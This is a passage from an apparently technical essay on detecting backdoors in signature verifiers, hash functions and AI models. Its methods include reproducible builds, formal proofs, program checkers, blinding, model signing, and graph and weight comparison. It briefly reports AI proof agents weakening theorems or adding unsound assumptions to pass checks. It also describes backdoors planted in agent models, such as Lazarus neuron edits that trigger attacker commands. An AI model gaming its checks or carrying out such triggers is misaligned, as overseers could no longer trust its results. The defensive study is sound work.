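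By then the first backdoored release was almost five weeks old. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that it got past the usual checks because an attacker using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years and become one of its maintainers.

- **Code review.** The bulk of the planted code was in compressed test files, which reviewers don't read as source code. The script that activated it was only in the release archives and not in the public repository.
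- **Signatures on releases.** The archives came with signature files, but a valid signature shows only who published an archive, and here the publisher was a genuine maintainer.
- **Fuzzing.** In July 2023 Jia Tan got Google's OSS-Fuzz service to test xz with one feature switched off. The backdoor later relied on that feature, although the change may have been innocent on its own.
- **Memory checking.** From 4 March, Red Hat's distributions saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for misuse of memory, at the very point where the planted code began. Jia Tan committed a misleading fix and then released a new version with adjusted attack files.

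A hash check on OpenSSH would have found nothing, because the xz backdoor left OpenSSH's files alone and changed the program only in memory. Luckily, most distributions that had adopted the backdoored xz had done so only in pre-release versions.

*MergeShuffle* (2026) describes a way to disable the backdoor without finding it, by rebuilding the infected library to keep only the code that a normal login used. Normal logins still worked, but the backdoor connection failed. This would probably be less effective against the verifier described by Bellare and colleagues, because every order passes through the hidden check and a successful forgery produces only the ordinary answer "true". Removing unused code also risks removing code that honest users need only rarely.

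### Reading the source

Someone who reads the source code of a corrupted verifier has a good chance of noticing the hidden check. A verifier normally receives the public key from outside, so a second key written into the code, with a second signature check that uses it, is hard to explain. The xz reviewers missed the backdoor because they weren't reading everything that went into the build. A review of the verifier is useful only if it covers every file used in the build and every library that can alter the running program.

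Software can narrow down the code that people have to review. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that compares each new version of a program with the previous one. Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records which types of system call (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) each input causes. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of types that doesn't occur in the new version's regression tests and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input. One test case was a compromised release of the file server vsFTPd, in which any username containing ":)" opened a remote shell. In that test, Lily reduced 1,407 changed lines to seven suspicious ones.

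Across 13 programs, Lily detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on single code changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% and 4.3% of runs on harmless versions, respectively. These are good results for a ten-minute test, but the benchmark's backdoors had triggers that a fuzzer can find, such as fixed strings or hard-coded passwords. A fuzzer won't forge a signature in ten minutes, and even if it did, the verifier could accept the forged order without making any unusual system call.

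Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that a cryptographic check like the one in xz can stop a fuzzer from reaching the backdoor. They add that the check could also expose the backdoor, because fuzzing services report which lines the tests never reached, and new code that nothing can reach may attract attention. That may be why the xz attackers interfered with fuzzing. An unreached line looks less suspicious when there are many others. In a sample of 337 code changes, fuzzing reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, mostly because the test set-ups were immature. A hidden branch would be easier to spot in a small, thoroughly tested verifier.

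### Matching the program to its source

Most companies install compiled programs, so reviewing the source can't show whether the installed verifier was compiled from it. A compromised build server could add a backdoor while compiling clean code. Reproducible builds address this. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb, 2021) describes the aim as making a given source tree always compile to exactly the same bits, so that several independent builders can compare their results. An attacker would have to compromise all the builders in the same way to tamper with the program unnoticed.

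*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a monitor that rebuilds every changed package, compares the hashes with the published ones and raises an alarm if they differ. A mismatch isn't proof of tampering, since a build may record the time or depend on the order of files on disk. Someone has to compare the two binaries to see whether the difference is a date or an extra function. If many packages fail to match for harmless reasons, a malicious mismatch is easy to overlook. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes an independent service that rebuilds Arch Linux's official packages. The packages that still needed fixing included the recommended tool for installing certificates from Let's Encrypt, a widely used certificate authority.

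If a vendor keeps its source secret, the bank can still compare its binary with other customers' copies. Identical copies show that the vendor hasn't singled out one bank, but they could all contain the same backdoor.

Rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have been useful, but few people were in a position to do it. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository, and for 9 the team couldn't identify where the code came from. They recommend recording the hash and exact source version of every release in a public log. Anyone could then rebuild the release from that version, and the owner of a stolen signing key would see releases they hadn't made.

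Reproducible builds still depend on the compiler. In 1984, Ken Thompson described how a corrupted compiler could insert a backdoor into a login program and into new copies of the compiler, without any sign of it in the source code of either. If every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, their results all match despite the backdoor. Lins and colleagues mention projects that rebuild the whole chain of tools from a small starting point, so less software has to be trusted.

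### Proofs that cover every input

Testing can't find the hidden check because it tries only some inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For a verifier, the proof must show that the code returns what the standard prescribes for every *vk*, *m* and σ. A corrupted verifier returns something else on at least one input, so no valid proof exists, whether or not anyone knows the trigger.

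Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most production code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) applied them to SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They transcribed the official standards into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and used two tools, Charon and Aeneas, to translate the library's Rust code into Lean. AI agents then wrote most of the proofs that the code matches the standards, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checked each logical step.

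The project covers 16,680 lines of Rust, with about 237,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so people can skip most of the Lean, but they still have to read the transcribed standards (2,827 lines) and the main theorem statements. The verified code includes SymCrypt's deployed SHA-3 code. The team also wrote and verified a new 3,352-line version of ML-DSA signatures, but it is experimental and Microsoft doesn't distribute it with SymCrypt.

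One bug the team found resembles a faulty verifier. It was in a comparison function in code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys. The function should return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers are equal and 0 if they aren't. It combined all the differences into one number, subtracted 1, divided by 256 instead of 65,536, and rounded down.

- Comparing 0 with 1 gives *d* = 1 and a result of 0, which is correct.
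- Comparing 0 with 65,535 gives *d* = 65,535 and a result of 65,534/256, or 255 after rounding down. The function treats the two numbers as equal.

A tester who tried only small differences would have missed this fault. The theorem covers all pairs of lists, so it can't be true of the faulty function, and Lean proved it automatically for the corrected one. The SymCrypt team independently found a different bug, in the SHA-3 code, by testing implementations against each other. That bug affected some ordinary sequences of calls. A hidden signature check never shows up in ordinary use, so proof has a much larger advantage over testing in detecting one.

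Ho and colleagues note that the proofs assume the standard was transcribed correctly and that the Rust compiler, the two translation tools and Lean's kernel are correct. The proofs also depend on the team's own models of special processor instructions, which it tested and compared with the manufacturers' manuals. They don't rule out leaks through timing.

The theorem statements need particular care. The team found that AI models still try to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal. If a theorem about a verifier covered only orders without a certain field, the proof could be flawless and the verifier could still contain a backdoor triggered by that field. The kernel can't detect this, because the weaker theorem is true.

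A proof about the verifier's own code also wouldn't have stopped the xz attack, which diverted calls before they reached the proper function. Lins and colleagues suggest running third-party libraries in separate processes, where they can't change the main program's memory. Browsers already do this with some components. It slows the program somewhat and, more importantly, takes developers a lot of time.

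### Comparing two verifiers on live orders

The bank can also run a second verifier, written by different people, on every order it receives and pay only if both accept. Comparing the two verifiers is useless before deployment because the tester would need the attacker's secret key to find an order on which they disagree. The comparison works in use because the corrupted verifier behaves correctly on all other orders, so the attacker has to submit one on which they disagree to exploit it.

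Suppose the bank has processed ten million genuine orders and the two verifiers have agreed on every one. The attacker then submits a forged order for $5,000. The corrupted verifier finds the attacker's signature and returns true. The second verifier, which lacks the backdoor, returns false because the signature doesn't match the company's public key. The bank withholds the payment, having caught the backdoor on its first use. It also now has the input that no tester could have produced. Exclusivity doesn't protect the attacker from this, because it covers only inputs that the attacker hasn't revealed.

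This is an online watchdog, and it works better for verifiers than for signers, because anyone can compute a verifier's one correct answer from public information. A bank that can't delay payments could store the accepted orders and run the second verifier on them overnight, though it would then detect a forgery only after the money had gone.

A disagreement doesn't show which verifier is wrong, so the bank has to check the order against the specification, perhaps with a third implementation. Libraries that haven't been tampered with sometimes disagree too, because they handle malformed signatures differently. If both verifiers must accept, a bug or deliberate tampering in either one can block genuine payments.

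The method depends mainly on how independent the two verifiers are. If both come from the same original code, they may share its faults, as the two official implementations of Dilithium did. Even separately written verifiers may call the same hash library. Bellare and colleagues show that an attacker who corrupts a hash function can add data to a new document to give it the same hash as an already signed one. Two verifiers that use that function would both accept the old signature on the new document, although neither contains a backdoor of its own. A shared compiler creates a similar risk.

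Comparing answers also protects the bank only if each verifier can do nothing but answer. In the xz attack, the planted code could run the attacker's command during the login check, so a second verifier's refusal might have come too late. Each verifier therefore needs its own process or machine, with no access to payments. The bank must then trust the code that collects the two answers and releases the money only if both are "true", but this code can be short enough for one person to read in full.

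## Algebraic tests that find faults and correct them

A truly independent second verifier can be hard to find, but many cryptographic functions obey simple algebraic laws that let a tester check a program without one. The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy those laws. For some functions, the same laws let a user get the right answer even for an input on which the program is wrong.

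### Checking one answer at a time

Blum and Kannan (1989) developed the idea of a program checker in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. A checker receives a program *P* and one input *x*, and may also run *P* on other inputs. Under Blum's definition, as given by Kompella and Adleman (1991) in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, the checker must output "correct" if *P* is right on every input and "buggy" if *P* is wrong on *x*. In either case, it may give the wrong output with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, where the user chooses *k*. If *P* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the checker may output either.

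A second, correct program would meet this definition, but anyone who had one wouldn't need *P*. Kompella and Adleman therefore require the checker's own work, not counting its calls to *P*, to take much less time than computing the function. A checker that fast can't be a second implementation of the function, so it is less likely to repeat the mistakes in *P*.

They built such a checker for modular exponentiation, *aᵇ* mod *m*, which is the main operation in RSA. The checker uses the law *aᵇ* · *aᶠ* = *aᵇ⁺ᶠ*. Suppose *P* is right for most exponents but wrong for *b*. The checker picks a random *f* and runs *P* on the exponents *b*, *f* and *b* + *f*. The last two results are probably right, so the wrong first result makes the equation false.

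The checker must first establish that *P* is right for most exponents. It starts with exponents short enough to check directly, then repeatedly doubles their length, using *P* to compute the powers for the shorter exponents. A 2,048-bit exponent takes 11 doublings, while computing the power takes about 2,000 multiplications. But the checker repeats each stage many times to reach the chosen confidence, and every call to *P* is a separate exponentiation, so the whole check takes far more computation than one signature.

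### Checking a signature before release

RSA signatures have a checker that needs much less computation, because anyone with the public key can reverse the signing operation. For example, suppose a toy key has *N* = 3233 = 61 · 53 and *e* = 17, and an order's hash is 2790. The correct signature is 65, because 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790. The company can do this calculation on every signature before sending it to the bank. This blocks the input trigger described earlier, where the signer outputs its key in place of a signature.

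The check also protects the key against accidents. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*, showed that a single wrong signature can break RSA if the signer uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a common way to speed up signing. The signer computes the signature separately modulo 61 and modulo 53, getting 4 and 12, and then finds the one number below 3233 that leaves both remainders, which is 65.

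Suppose a hardware glitch changes the 12 to 13. The two halves then combine to 1285. An outsider who knows the order computes 1285¹⁷ mod 3233 and gets 2485 instead of 2790. Because the half modulo 61 was right, their difference, 305, is a multiple of 61. The outsider can then factor the key by using Euclid's algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of 305 and 3233, which is 61.

This can happen without anyone tampering with the signer. A company that checks signatures before releasing them discards 1285, so the outsider never sees it. Austein (2015), in *RSA-CRT fault based key leakage*, notes that the check takes relatively little computation for RSA but probably at least as much as signing for ECDSA. Even for RSA, some developers have been reluctant to accept the extra computation. The cryptlib library included the check but left it off by default, together with other protections that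 its author said could slow private-key operations by up to 10%.

### The linearity test

A checker deals with one answer, but a buyer may want to know before installing a program whether it is right on most inputs. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed tests for this that need no trusted copy of the program. The basic one applies to *linear* functions, meaning those for which

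*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for all *x* and *y*.

Taking remainders is linear in this sense if the additions on the left are modulo the same number. RSA signing is also linear, with multiplication in place of addition, because the signature on a product is the product of the signatures.

The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and rejects the program if the first two outputs don't add up to the third. Let δ be the fraction of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function. If exactly one of the three outputs differs from that function, the test must fail. Each of the three inputs is random, and any two of them are independent, so the chance that exactly one output differs is at least 3δ − 6δ². The second term accounts for cases in which two outputs differ.

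Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, give this bound for all finite groups. For a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs, it comes to

3 · 0.05 − 6 · 0.05² = 0.135,

so each trial rejects the program with probability at least 13.5%. All of *n* trials miss with probability at most 0.865ⁿ, which falls below 1% at *n* = 32. The original analysis guaranteed only 2δ/9, or about 1.1% per trial, and a tester relying on it would have run 413 trials for the same confidence. The test itself was the same. The formula 3δ − 6δ² starts to fall once δ passes a quarter, but from there on the rejection probability is always at least 2/9, so 32 trials are enough for any program that is at least 5% away from linear.

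The number of trials doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are, so testing a function of 2,048-bit numbers takes no more trials than testing one of 8-bit numbers.

A program that always outputs 0 passes every trial of the linearity test, even though it may compute the wrong function. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes a second test that compares the program's outputs on neighbouring inputs. If a program is supposed to compute *x* mod *R*, its output must go up by 1 (modulo *R*) whenever the input goes up by 1. A program that computes 2*x* mod *R* passes the linearity test but fails this one, because its output goes up by 2.

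Warmbrand also gives the constants for testing modular multiplication with both tests. The combined tester rejects any program that is wrong on at least 1/16 of inputs and passes any that is wrong on at most 1/864. It may do either for error rates in between. Keeping the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a thousand takes about 9,600 linearity trials and 265 neighbour trials, or roughly 29,000 runs of the program. That is a lot for a fairly coarse verdict, but a computer can do them in seconds.

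The tester must also be able to submit *x* + *y* whenever it can submit *x* and *y*. A component that accepts only inputs in a certain format may not allow this. *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (2026) studies one such restriction, where the valid inputs are the bit strings with equally many zeros and ones. With an earlier four-query test for these inputs, a function that passed 99% of the time was guaranteed to agree with a linear function on only 50.2% of them, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 2026 paper extends the original test to these inputs.

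A rare trigger defeats the linearity test just as it defeats ordinary random testing. If a program is wrong on one input in 2¹²⁸, a trial includes that input with probability at most 3/2¹²⁸, so the program will almost certainly pass. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof of Correctness* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) uses a definition that only requires a self-tester to reject programs that are wrong on at least a stated fraction of inputs, so missing this program does not violate the definition.

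### Getting right answers from a faulty program

A function is *random self-reducible* if you can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. Linear functions have this property, since *f*(*x*) = *f*(*u*) + *f*(*x* − *u*) for any *u*, and if *u* is random, *x* − *u* is random too. *Self-correction* uses this property to get correct answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs. The user runs the program on *u* and *x* − *u* and adds the results, without running it on *x*.

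*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to machine-learning models and introduces it with a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*. To add *x* and *y*, the corrector picks a random *u* and has *P* compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, and then the sum of the two results. For *n* = 100, *x* = 37, *y* = 85 and *u* = 50, the three results are 87, 35 and 22, and 22 is also 37 + 85 modulo 100.

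Suppose that *n* is large and *P* is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. This is worse than the 85% from using *P* directly, but each new *u* gives a fresh chance, so the corrector can repeat the process and take the most common answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such votes, at least half of 270 runs go wrong with probability at most

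exp(−2 · 270 · 0.114²) ≈ 0.0009,

where 0.114 is the margin by which 61.4% exceeds one half. The vote therefore errs less than once in a thousand, for every *x* and *y*, including those on which *P* itself is always wrong.

An attacker would place the faults deliberately, for example by making *P* wrong on every sum that begins with 37. Those sums are a tiny fraction of all inputs when *n* is large, but the corrector's first call always includes *x*, so if *x* is 37, all 270 runs go wrong.

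The corrector can prevent this by sending the program only random inputs. In Warmbrand's version for modular multiplication, the corrector randomly splits both numbers, *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, and adds up the four products *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₁*y*₂, *x*₂*y*₁ and *x*₂*y*₂. Each call uses a uniformly random pair, so the chance of an error depends on how many pairs are faulty, not on which ones the attacker chose. If *P* is wrong on at most 1/16 of pairs, all four products are right at least three times in four, and 83 rounds reduce the chance of error to below one in a thousand.

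Self-correction also works against rare triggers that testing misses. If a program that computes a linear function is wrong on one input in 2¹²⁸, and the user needs the answer for that input, the corrector sends the program two random inputs instead. The chance that either is the trigger is at most 2/2¹²⁸, so the user almost certainly gets the right answer, but doesn't learn that the trigger exists.

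| Method | Program wrong on 15% of inputs | Program wrong on one input in 2¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, on each answer | Flags wrong answers, and perhaps some right ones | Flags the wrong answer when somebody submits the trigger |
| Self-tester, before use | Rejects the program | Passes the program |
| Self-corrector, on each input | Gives the right answer by majority vote | Gives the right answer, even on the trigger |

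These results assume that the program is a fixed function with no memory. A program that stores its inputs could add *u* to *x* − *u* to recover *x* and recognise the trigger. The user can prevent this by resetting the program between calls or by sending the two inputs to separate copies that can't communicate.

### Signing an order that the signer never sees

In RSA, self-correction needs only one call, and memory doesn't help the attacker. Suppose the signer from the toy example has a backdoor and outputs its key when it receives the hash 2790. Checking the output before release would stop the key from getting out, but the company still wouldn't have a signature for the order. A small trusted program between the company's systems and the signer can get that signature by *blinding* the hash.

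1. The program picks a random number *r*, here 2, and computes 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752.
2. It multiplies the hash by this number and gets 2790 · 1752 mod 3233 = 3017.
3. It sends 3017 to the signer, which returns 130.
4. It divides 130 by 2 and gets 65, the signature on 2790.
5. It confirms that 65¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2790 and releases the signature.

The signer computes (*h* · *rᵉ*)ᵈ, where *d* is the secret exponent and *h* is the hash. This equals *hᵈ* · *r*, because raising *r* to the power *e* and then *d* gives *r* again. Dividing by *r* leaves *hᵈ*, the ordinary signature. If *r* is chosen at random from the numbers that have no factor in common with *N*, the number sent to the signer is equally likely to be any of those numbers, whatever the order was. A dishonest shop can still put a trigger in a reference number, but the signer receives nothing that depends on it.

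The last step replaces the majority vote. If the result fails the check, the program discards it and tries again with a new *r*. Even if the signer were wrong on 15% of inputs, all five of the first five tries would fail for fewer than one order in ten thousand.

Many RSA libraries already blind their inputs to stop attackers from learning the key by timing the signer. But they do this inside the signer, so anyone who corrupts the signer can remove the blinding. To protect against a corrupted signer, a separate program outside it has to do the blinding. That program needs no secret key, so its code can be short and easy to review.

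Blinding has a drawback for systems that approve actions, because a signer that can't read an order can't reject one that exceeds the limit. Some signing devices enforce such rules themselves. With blinding, those rules have to move to a gate in front of the device, and anyone who gets past that gate can have any order signed.

The method also needs signatures that multiply as RSA's do, which rules out ECDSA. Kompella and Adleman point out that their checker also works for elliptic curves, where multiplying a point by a number takes the place of exponentiation. A company could therefore check or correct this multiplication in ECDSA, but that wouldn't protect it against a signer that chooses its nonces to leak the key.

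### Functions without algebraic laws

Some functions have no law for a corrector to use. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved a limit for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. One example is deciding whether some selection of offers adds up exactly to a given budget. They showed that no NP-complete problem is random self-reducible with all the random inputs fixed in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems) collapses to its third level. Most complexity theorists don't expect that collapse.

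Hash functions matter more here because signers and verifiers both depend on them. Designers of hash functions try to eliminate any relation between the hashes of different inputs, which leaves a corrector nothing to use.

*Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a corrupted hash function could let an attacker log in as an administrator. The computer stores only the hash ρ of the administrator's password. At login it hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with ρ. The corrupted function behaves normally unless the input begins with a secret string *z*, in which case it outputs whatever comes after *z*. An attacker who has seen ρ types *z* followed by ρ. The function outputs ρ, so the computer lets the attacker in.

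Russell and colleagues model the hash function as a *random oracle*, an ideal function whose value at each input is an independent random string. Because the values are independent, nobody can reconstruct a corrupted value from the values at other inputs. Instead, they aim to use the corrupted function to build a new one that behaves like an uncorrupted random function on every input.

Once the attacker has supplied the corrupted function, somebody draws random strings *r*₁ to *rₗ* and publishes them. To hash *x*, a user combines it with each string by XOR (⊕, which flips the bits of *x* wherever the string has a 1), hashes each result, combines those hashes by XOR, and hashes once more:

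new hash of *x* = *h*₀(*h*₁(*x* ⊕ *r*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ *hₗ*(*x* ⊕ *rₗ*)).

The functions *h*₀ to *hₗ* can all come from one hash function, by putting a different number in front of the input for each. The random strings must be chosen after the hash function's implementation is fixed, because an attacker who knew them beforehand could choose triggers to fit them. Publishing them afterwards does no harm, and anyone computing the new hash needs them.

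A single random string would be too few. The attacker could plant a trigger *m* in *h*₁, wait for *r*₁, and submit *m* ⊕ *r*₁, which the construction turns back into *m*. Two strings don't help much, because the attacker can make *h*₁ react to the first half of its input and *h*₂ to the second half, then submit an input whose halves set off both triggers. With enough strings the attack fails, because for every *x* at least one inner call avoids the triggers and contributes an output the attacker can't predict.

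The theorem requires more than *n* + 4 strings for *n*-bit inputs. For 256-bit inputs, that means at least 261 inner hashes and one outer hash instead of a single hash call, plus about 8 kilobytes of public randomness. Each inner hash must also be three times as long as the input. This overhead might be acceptable for a login or a purchase, but not for hashing large files.

The proven level of security is also weak at practical sizes. The bound on the attacker's advantage includes the term √*l* · *q* · ε^(1/16), where *l* is the number of strings, *q* is the number of hash queries the attacker makes and ε is the corrupted fraction of inputs. Even with one corrupted input in 2²⁵⁶, ε^(1/16) is only 2⁻¹⁶. Ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, the bound exceeds 1 after about 4,000 queries and so guarantees nothing. An ordinary computer can make that many in a fraction of a second.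 This doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the bound may be far too pessimistic, as the linearity test's was until somebody found a better proof.

Russell and colleagues published the construction in 2018 with only a sketch of the proof. In 2020, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a gap in that sketch, gave a different proof that the construction is secure, and proposed a variant that needs less public randomness. The 2024 paper gives the original argument in full. The signature scheme in *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* relies on this construction to correct its hash function.

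Self-correction of RSA returns the same signature an honest signer would have produced, so the bank doesn't have to change anything. But the corrected hash is a new function whose outputs don't match those of SHA-256. If the company used it to fingerprint orders, the shop and the bank would have to use it too, with the same random strings. For a standard hash function, it is usually easier to compare the outputs of several implementations on live data, or to install one with a machine-checked proof, such as the SHA-3 code in SymCrypt.

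## Checking that the files and the machine are the expected ones

The weights of a learned gate are ordinary files, so a company can check exactly whether they are the files it meant to install, even though the gate has no algebraic laws or exact specification to test against. The company can also ask for evidence about the machine that runs them, which matters when the gate runs on somebody else's servers.

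### A signed model release

Suppose a vendor supplies the model behind the company's learned gate. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing model releases. When the vendor uses this format with Sigstore, a public service for signing software, the release goes through six steps.

1. The vendor's signing program hashes every file in the release, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into units the model can process).
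2. It writes the hashes into a list, the *manifest*.
3. Sigstore checks the vendor's login and issues a certificate that ties a public key to the vendor's identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. The vendor uploads the model together with the signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains them.
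6. Before loading the model, the company hashes the files it received, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the signature, the vendor's identity and the log proof.

Because one signature covers the whole list, nobody can pair the weights from one release with the configuration from another.

This log, like the release log that Lins and colleagues recommended after the xz attack, lets the vendor notice signatures it didn't authorise. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says this includes signatures made by a rogue insider. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it and the top hash covers everything. Proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes. Deleting an entry would change the top hash, and outsiders can keep a copy of that hash to compare.

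NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025). Checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that operators still have to set up verification of model downloads by hand. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, can check a program's signature before starting it, but the model is often downloaded separately afterwards, and that check does not cover it.

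Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the downloader of KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed is a poor reason to skip the check. Hashing in a separate pass after the download added as much as 53%.

The proposal also lets a company *pin* a model by recording the expected hash in advance and refusing anything else. This catches some substitutions that signature checking misses. If an attacker who controls the storage swaps the current model for an older release with a known weakness, the vendor's old signature is still valid, but the hash doesn't match the pinned one. Neither method detects changes made after the check. Another program with access to the same storage volume could alter the files later, and if the model server then restarts on its own, it loads the altered files without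 a new check.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A successful check proves that the files are, bit for bit, the ones somebody signed under the vendor's identity. The signed model can still contain a backdoor, as the xz archives did despite their genuine signatures.

Many users run a *quantised* version of a model instead of the files that the publisher signed. Someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to about four bits each so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The publisher's signature doesn't cover the rounded file, and a signature by the third party shows only who made it. To check that the rounded file came from the signed original, somebody has to repeat the rounding and get the same bytes, as with a reproducible build.

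In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on the Hugging Face hub. None recorded the build environment, so an outsider couldn't repeat the quantisation from the record alone. The obstacle seems to be mainly poor record-keeping. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe, and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on standard x86 processors. A single compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tried, and the model predicted text almost as well as before.

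If the bytes don't match exactly, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with eight billion, could pass for harmless variation between build environments. Their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit, so they rely on exact matches. An exact match doesn't help if the attacker has designed the full-precision weights to misbehave only after rounding, because the third party produces the backdoor by rounding them honestly.

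A release signature may also cover too few files. The 2026 paper *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out the templates that wrap the user's text before it reaches the model. It adds that signing the complete bundle and checking it when the model runs would block the attack it studies.

Other parts of the system don't exist yet when the vendor signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists places outside the weights where someone could plant a dormant instruction, including an agent's memory, its start-up prompt and the descriptions of its tools. A learned gate can also depend on a setting. Suppose the model scores each purchase from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request, and the company approves anything above 0.9. Someone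 who changes 0.9 to 0.1 in a configuration file can get purchases approved that fit the request poorly, and the model's hash will still be correct.

| Part of the system | Who changes it | What a hash can do |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, tokenizer, wrapper code | The vendor, at each release | Covers them if the vendor includes them in the manifest |
| The gate's instructions and approval threshold | The company | Covers them if the company signs its own configuration |
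| Tool descriptions, skills and plug-ins | Outside suppliers, at any time | Fixes one reviewed version, so each update needs another review |
| Memory and stored documents | The system itself, during use | Very little, because the contents are supposed to change |

The procedure for tools in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) is much the same as the one for models. In it, systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, check a signed manifest before execution and then log it. For memory, the company can record where each entry came from and prevent the purchasing agent from writing anything that the gate will later read.

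### Comparing the structure with the declared architecture

If the vendor's own release contains the backdoor, the company has to look inside the model. One part of the model, its architecture, has an exact specification. The architecture defines a *computation graph*, the list of operations the model performs and the connections between them. An *architectural backdoor* is a set of extra operations hidden in this graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) gives the example of a side branch that outputs zero on ordinary inputs and overrides the model's answer when the trigger appears.

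Retraining doesn't remove such a branch, because the branch isn't stored in the weights. Childress and colleagues report that Langford and colleagues reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of a backdoor in a comparison model's weights fell below 2%.

The same property makes the branch easier to find, because an inspector can compare the graph with the declared architecture operation by operation. Language models mostly repeat one block dozens of times. If block 17 contains a comparison that no other block has, the vendor should be able to explain it. Software is better suited to this work than people. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch.

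Compilers and export tools rewrite graphs to make them run faster, so not every difference is suspicious. A corrupted compiler could also add a branch after the inspection, so the inspector has to examine the version that will actually run. Automatic warnings also need follow-up. Protect AI's Guardian scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 problems, some of them possible architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues call the possible backdoors suspicious rather than confirmed, because nobody has publicly shown that the dormant branches can be triggered.

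A company that knows the model's architecture can discard the vendor's graph and load only the weights into its own trusted code for that architecture. This removes any branch hidden in the vendor's graph, so a backdoor in the model itself would have to be in the weights.

### Comparing the weights with the declared base model

Vendors often start from a published base model and *fine-tune* it, training it further on their own examples. The inspector can compare the vendor's model with the base model. If the vendor says the weights are unchanged, a single differing byte contradicts this. If the vendor fine-tuned the model, a large share of the weights may differ, so the inspector has to look at the pattern of the changes.

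One way is to compare *neurons*, units that each have their own small set of weights. If a neuron has weights **w** in the base model and **w**′ in the vendor's version, its relative change is

‖**w**′ − **w**‖ / ‖**w**‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector. Suppose that fine-tuning moved most neurons by 1% or 2% and that seven neurons moved by more than 100%. Ordinary training is an unlikely explanation for those seven.

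This pattern is worth looking for because an attacker can plant a backdoor in an agent's model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed this in November with a method called Lazarus, described in *Lazare, veni foras*. When an ordinary string such as a date appears in the agent's context, the model outputs a command the attacker chose. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which an insider or a compromised storage account could provide.

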